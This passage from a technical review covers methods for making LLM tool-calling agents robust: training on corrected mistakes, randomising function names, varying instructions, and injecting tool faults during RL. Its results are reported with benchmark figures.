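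The researchers also did not train an RL agent on the same disturbances. The RL agent trained without them kept 70% of its accuracy on the same misleading-description test, 97 to 99% when an error named a spare tool, and 96% in the medical directory. PAFT's equivalent figures are about 96%, 95% and 90%. Better recordings can thus bring SFT close to ordinary RL or ahead of it, but this comparison doesn't show which method is better, because RL might also improve with disturbed training.

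### Learning from corrected mistakes

PAFT adds faults in the tools. Recordings can also contain the agent's own mistakes, which need different treatment because the agent should not copy them. Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, had GPT-4o invent environments and tasks suited to people with various jobs and interests. The model then played both the environment and the agent, making at least two mistakes in each recording and correcting them. Training kept the mistakes in the history but excluded them from the objective:

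$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \mathbf{1}(a_i)\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_i)$ is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a mistake. The model learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 8,000 recordings that contained mistakes and corrections, but excluded the mistakes from the training objective. In five environments it had not trained in, its average success rate, weighted by the number of tasks, was 31%. Training on recordings without mistakes or corrections gave 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Including the mistakes in the training objective lowered the rate to 18%. The evidence is therefore clearer for excluding mistakes from the objective than for including corrections in the recordings.

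Fu and colleagues also reworded the commands in ALFWorld, for example from "go to" to "move to". Two models that had trained in ALFWorld by SFT fell from 67% and 62% to averages of 38% and 37% over four rewordings. AgentRefine, trained on 32,000 recordings, rose from 45% to an average of 50%. The published averages differ slightly because they include the original score and a retrained version of each model. AgentRefine had an advantage because it had never trained in ALFWorld and so had not learned the original commands there.

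The corrections do not explain this robustness. In the smaller experiment, the model averaged 48.5% on reworded commands with corrections in its training data and 48.7% without them. Halving the number of recordings cut the average to 29.7%. Training on many different environments, each with its own commands, is a more plausible cause.

*PALADIN* (2025) gives recovery steps extra weight by adding a second loss term that covers only those steps. At run time, its agent also looks up the most similar of more than 55 known failures and carries out the matching remedy. The lookup may therefore contribute as much to a successful recovery as the training does.

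### Replacing names with random strings

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, went further than PAFT's rewording by making names useless as clues. During training, they replaced the names of functions and parameters with random strings and changed the correct answers to match. They also randomised default values and moved them into the descriptions. They call this function masking.

Randomising tool names during training should push a model to read them from the prompt instead of memorising them. If a tool always has the same name, a model can reach an equally low loss by remembering the name or by copying it from the prompt. If each example instead draws the name from 1,000 equally likely strings, a model that ignores the prompt can give the right name a probability of only 1/1,000, for a loss of about 6.9, while a model that finds the right description and copies the name beside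 it can bring the loss close to zero.

Hammer's training recipe, which included masking, improved results on unfamiliar tools. On five sets of tests, a DeepSeek-Coder model with about 7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 74.9 out of 100 for choosing the right functions and arguments. xLAM-7B, which other researchers had built from the same model family and trained on the same main dataset, averaged 67.7. Hammer's training also included 7,500 extra examples in which no function was suitable, so masking was not the only difference.

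A smaller experiment varied only the share of training examples that were masked. More masking slowed learning on the collection used for training but improved results on a different one. A developer who tested only on familiar tools could easily conclude that masking was harmful.

As the share of examples with no suitable function rose, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got better at recognising when not to call a function but worse at making correct calls. A share of about 10% gave the best overall balance in this experiment. The trade-off makes the missing figure for PAFT's wrongful refusals more important, because its 99.6% refusal rate could come with a similar loss of correct calls.

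### Varying the instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to the card game that Chu and colleagues had used to argue that SFT memorises. They also tested whether models could use new names for the moves in Sokoban, which are normally up, down, left and right.

After SFT with fixed instructions, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles and none with renamed moves. The researchers then built a fake version in which the prompt asked for moves as numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction. The researchers think the model treats any part of the prompt that never varies during training as irrelevant.

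To make the instructions matter, they gave the four moves new random names in every training example. In the card game, they varied the values of the jack, queen and king. They also tried training on written reasoning instead of answers alone. The table gives the success rates for Qwen:

| Training | Sokoban: original | Sokoban: moves renamed as symbols | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: original | Cards: all face cards worth 5 | Cards: face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
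|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed instructions | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, fixed instructions with reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, varied instructions with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 55% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Training with varied instructions fixed the failure on renamed moves, and the resulting SFT model did better than the RL model. It did not help with harder puzzles, and it barely changed the result on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. No card in training was worth more than 10, so the model had to calculate with unfamiliar numbers as well as read the rule. Written reasoning did help with this rule.

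This is strong evidence that SFT can do more than memorise. It is weaker evidence that developers can do without RL, because the written reasoning came from another model that the researchers had trained by RL on the same games. They also used average scores across the tests, including the changed ones, to choose which saved version of each model to report. The published comparison does not include an RL model trained with varied instructions.

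The researchers also tried penalising SFT for moving the model away from its base. This helped with new instructions, but less than varying the instructions did. Staying close to the base model, which Shenfeld and colleagues use to explain why RL forgets less, was therefore not enough on its own. The results fit Ren and colleagues' broader conclusion that how well SFT generalises depends on the data, the length of training and the model's ability.

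### Disturbances unlike those in training

Developers cannot anticipate every change, so an agent also needs to cope with disturbances that were absent from its training. PAFT provides only limited evidence on this. Lv and colleagues generated its training alterations without using the test variations, but both training and testing included redirections and fatal errors. The misleading description is a better test of transfer, because the training recordings included reworded tools but no familiar names used misleadingly.

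In a clearer test with RL, Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 16 kinds of disturbance, such as typos, duplicate tools and misleading names. They left out errors that occur while a tool is running and expected no improvement on them, but the model recovered about 27% of the accuracy that a version trained on clean examples lost to such errors. On undisturbed tasks, its accuracy was almost the same as that version's, at 64.3% compared with 63.8%.

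The model recovered about the same share of the performance lost to misleading names, even though it had trained on those. The training therefore also helped with unfamiliar errors, but most of the loss remained even for the kind of disturbance the model had practiced on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had become more persistent. In all six error tests, calling the correct tool again earned full credit, so persistence always helped. Persistence would be a fault in an agent whose only useful tool had permanently stopped working.

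RL can make an agent too persistent. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues injected tool faults during RL and found that training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds unless they penalised distance from the reference model. By then, the repetition rate had passed 80%. With the penalty, their 4-billion-parameter model improved under faults, and its success rate without them stayed at about 64%. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved under faults, from 33.3% to 37.4%, but fell from 58.3% to 56.8% without them.

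Although these tests used the same types of fault as training, the smaller model's gain shrank outside the shopping domain. On telecommunications tasks, the change was within the margin of error. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) proposes disturbing both users' requests and tool results during training, and adjusting the difficulty gradually to keep learning stable. A wider range of disturbances may prepare an agent for more situations, but only tests with new kinds of fault can show whether it has learned more than how to handle the faults it trained on.
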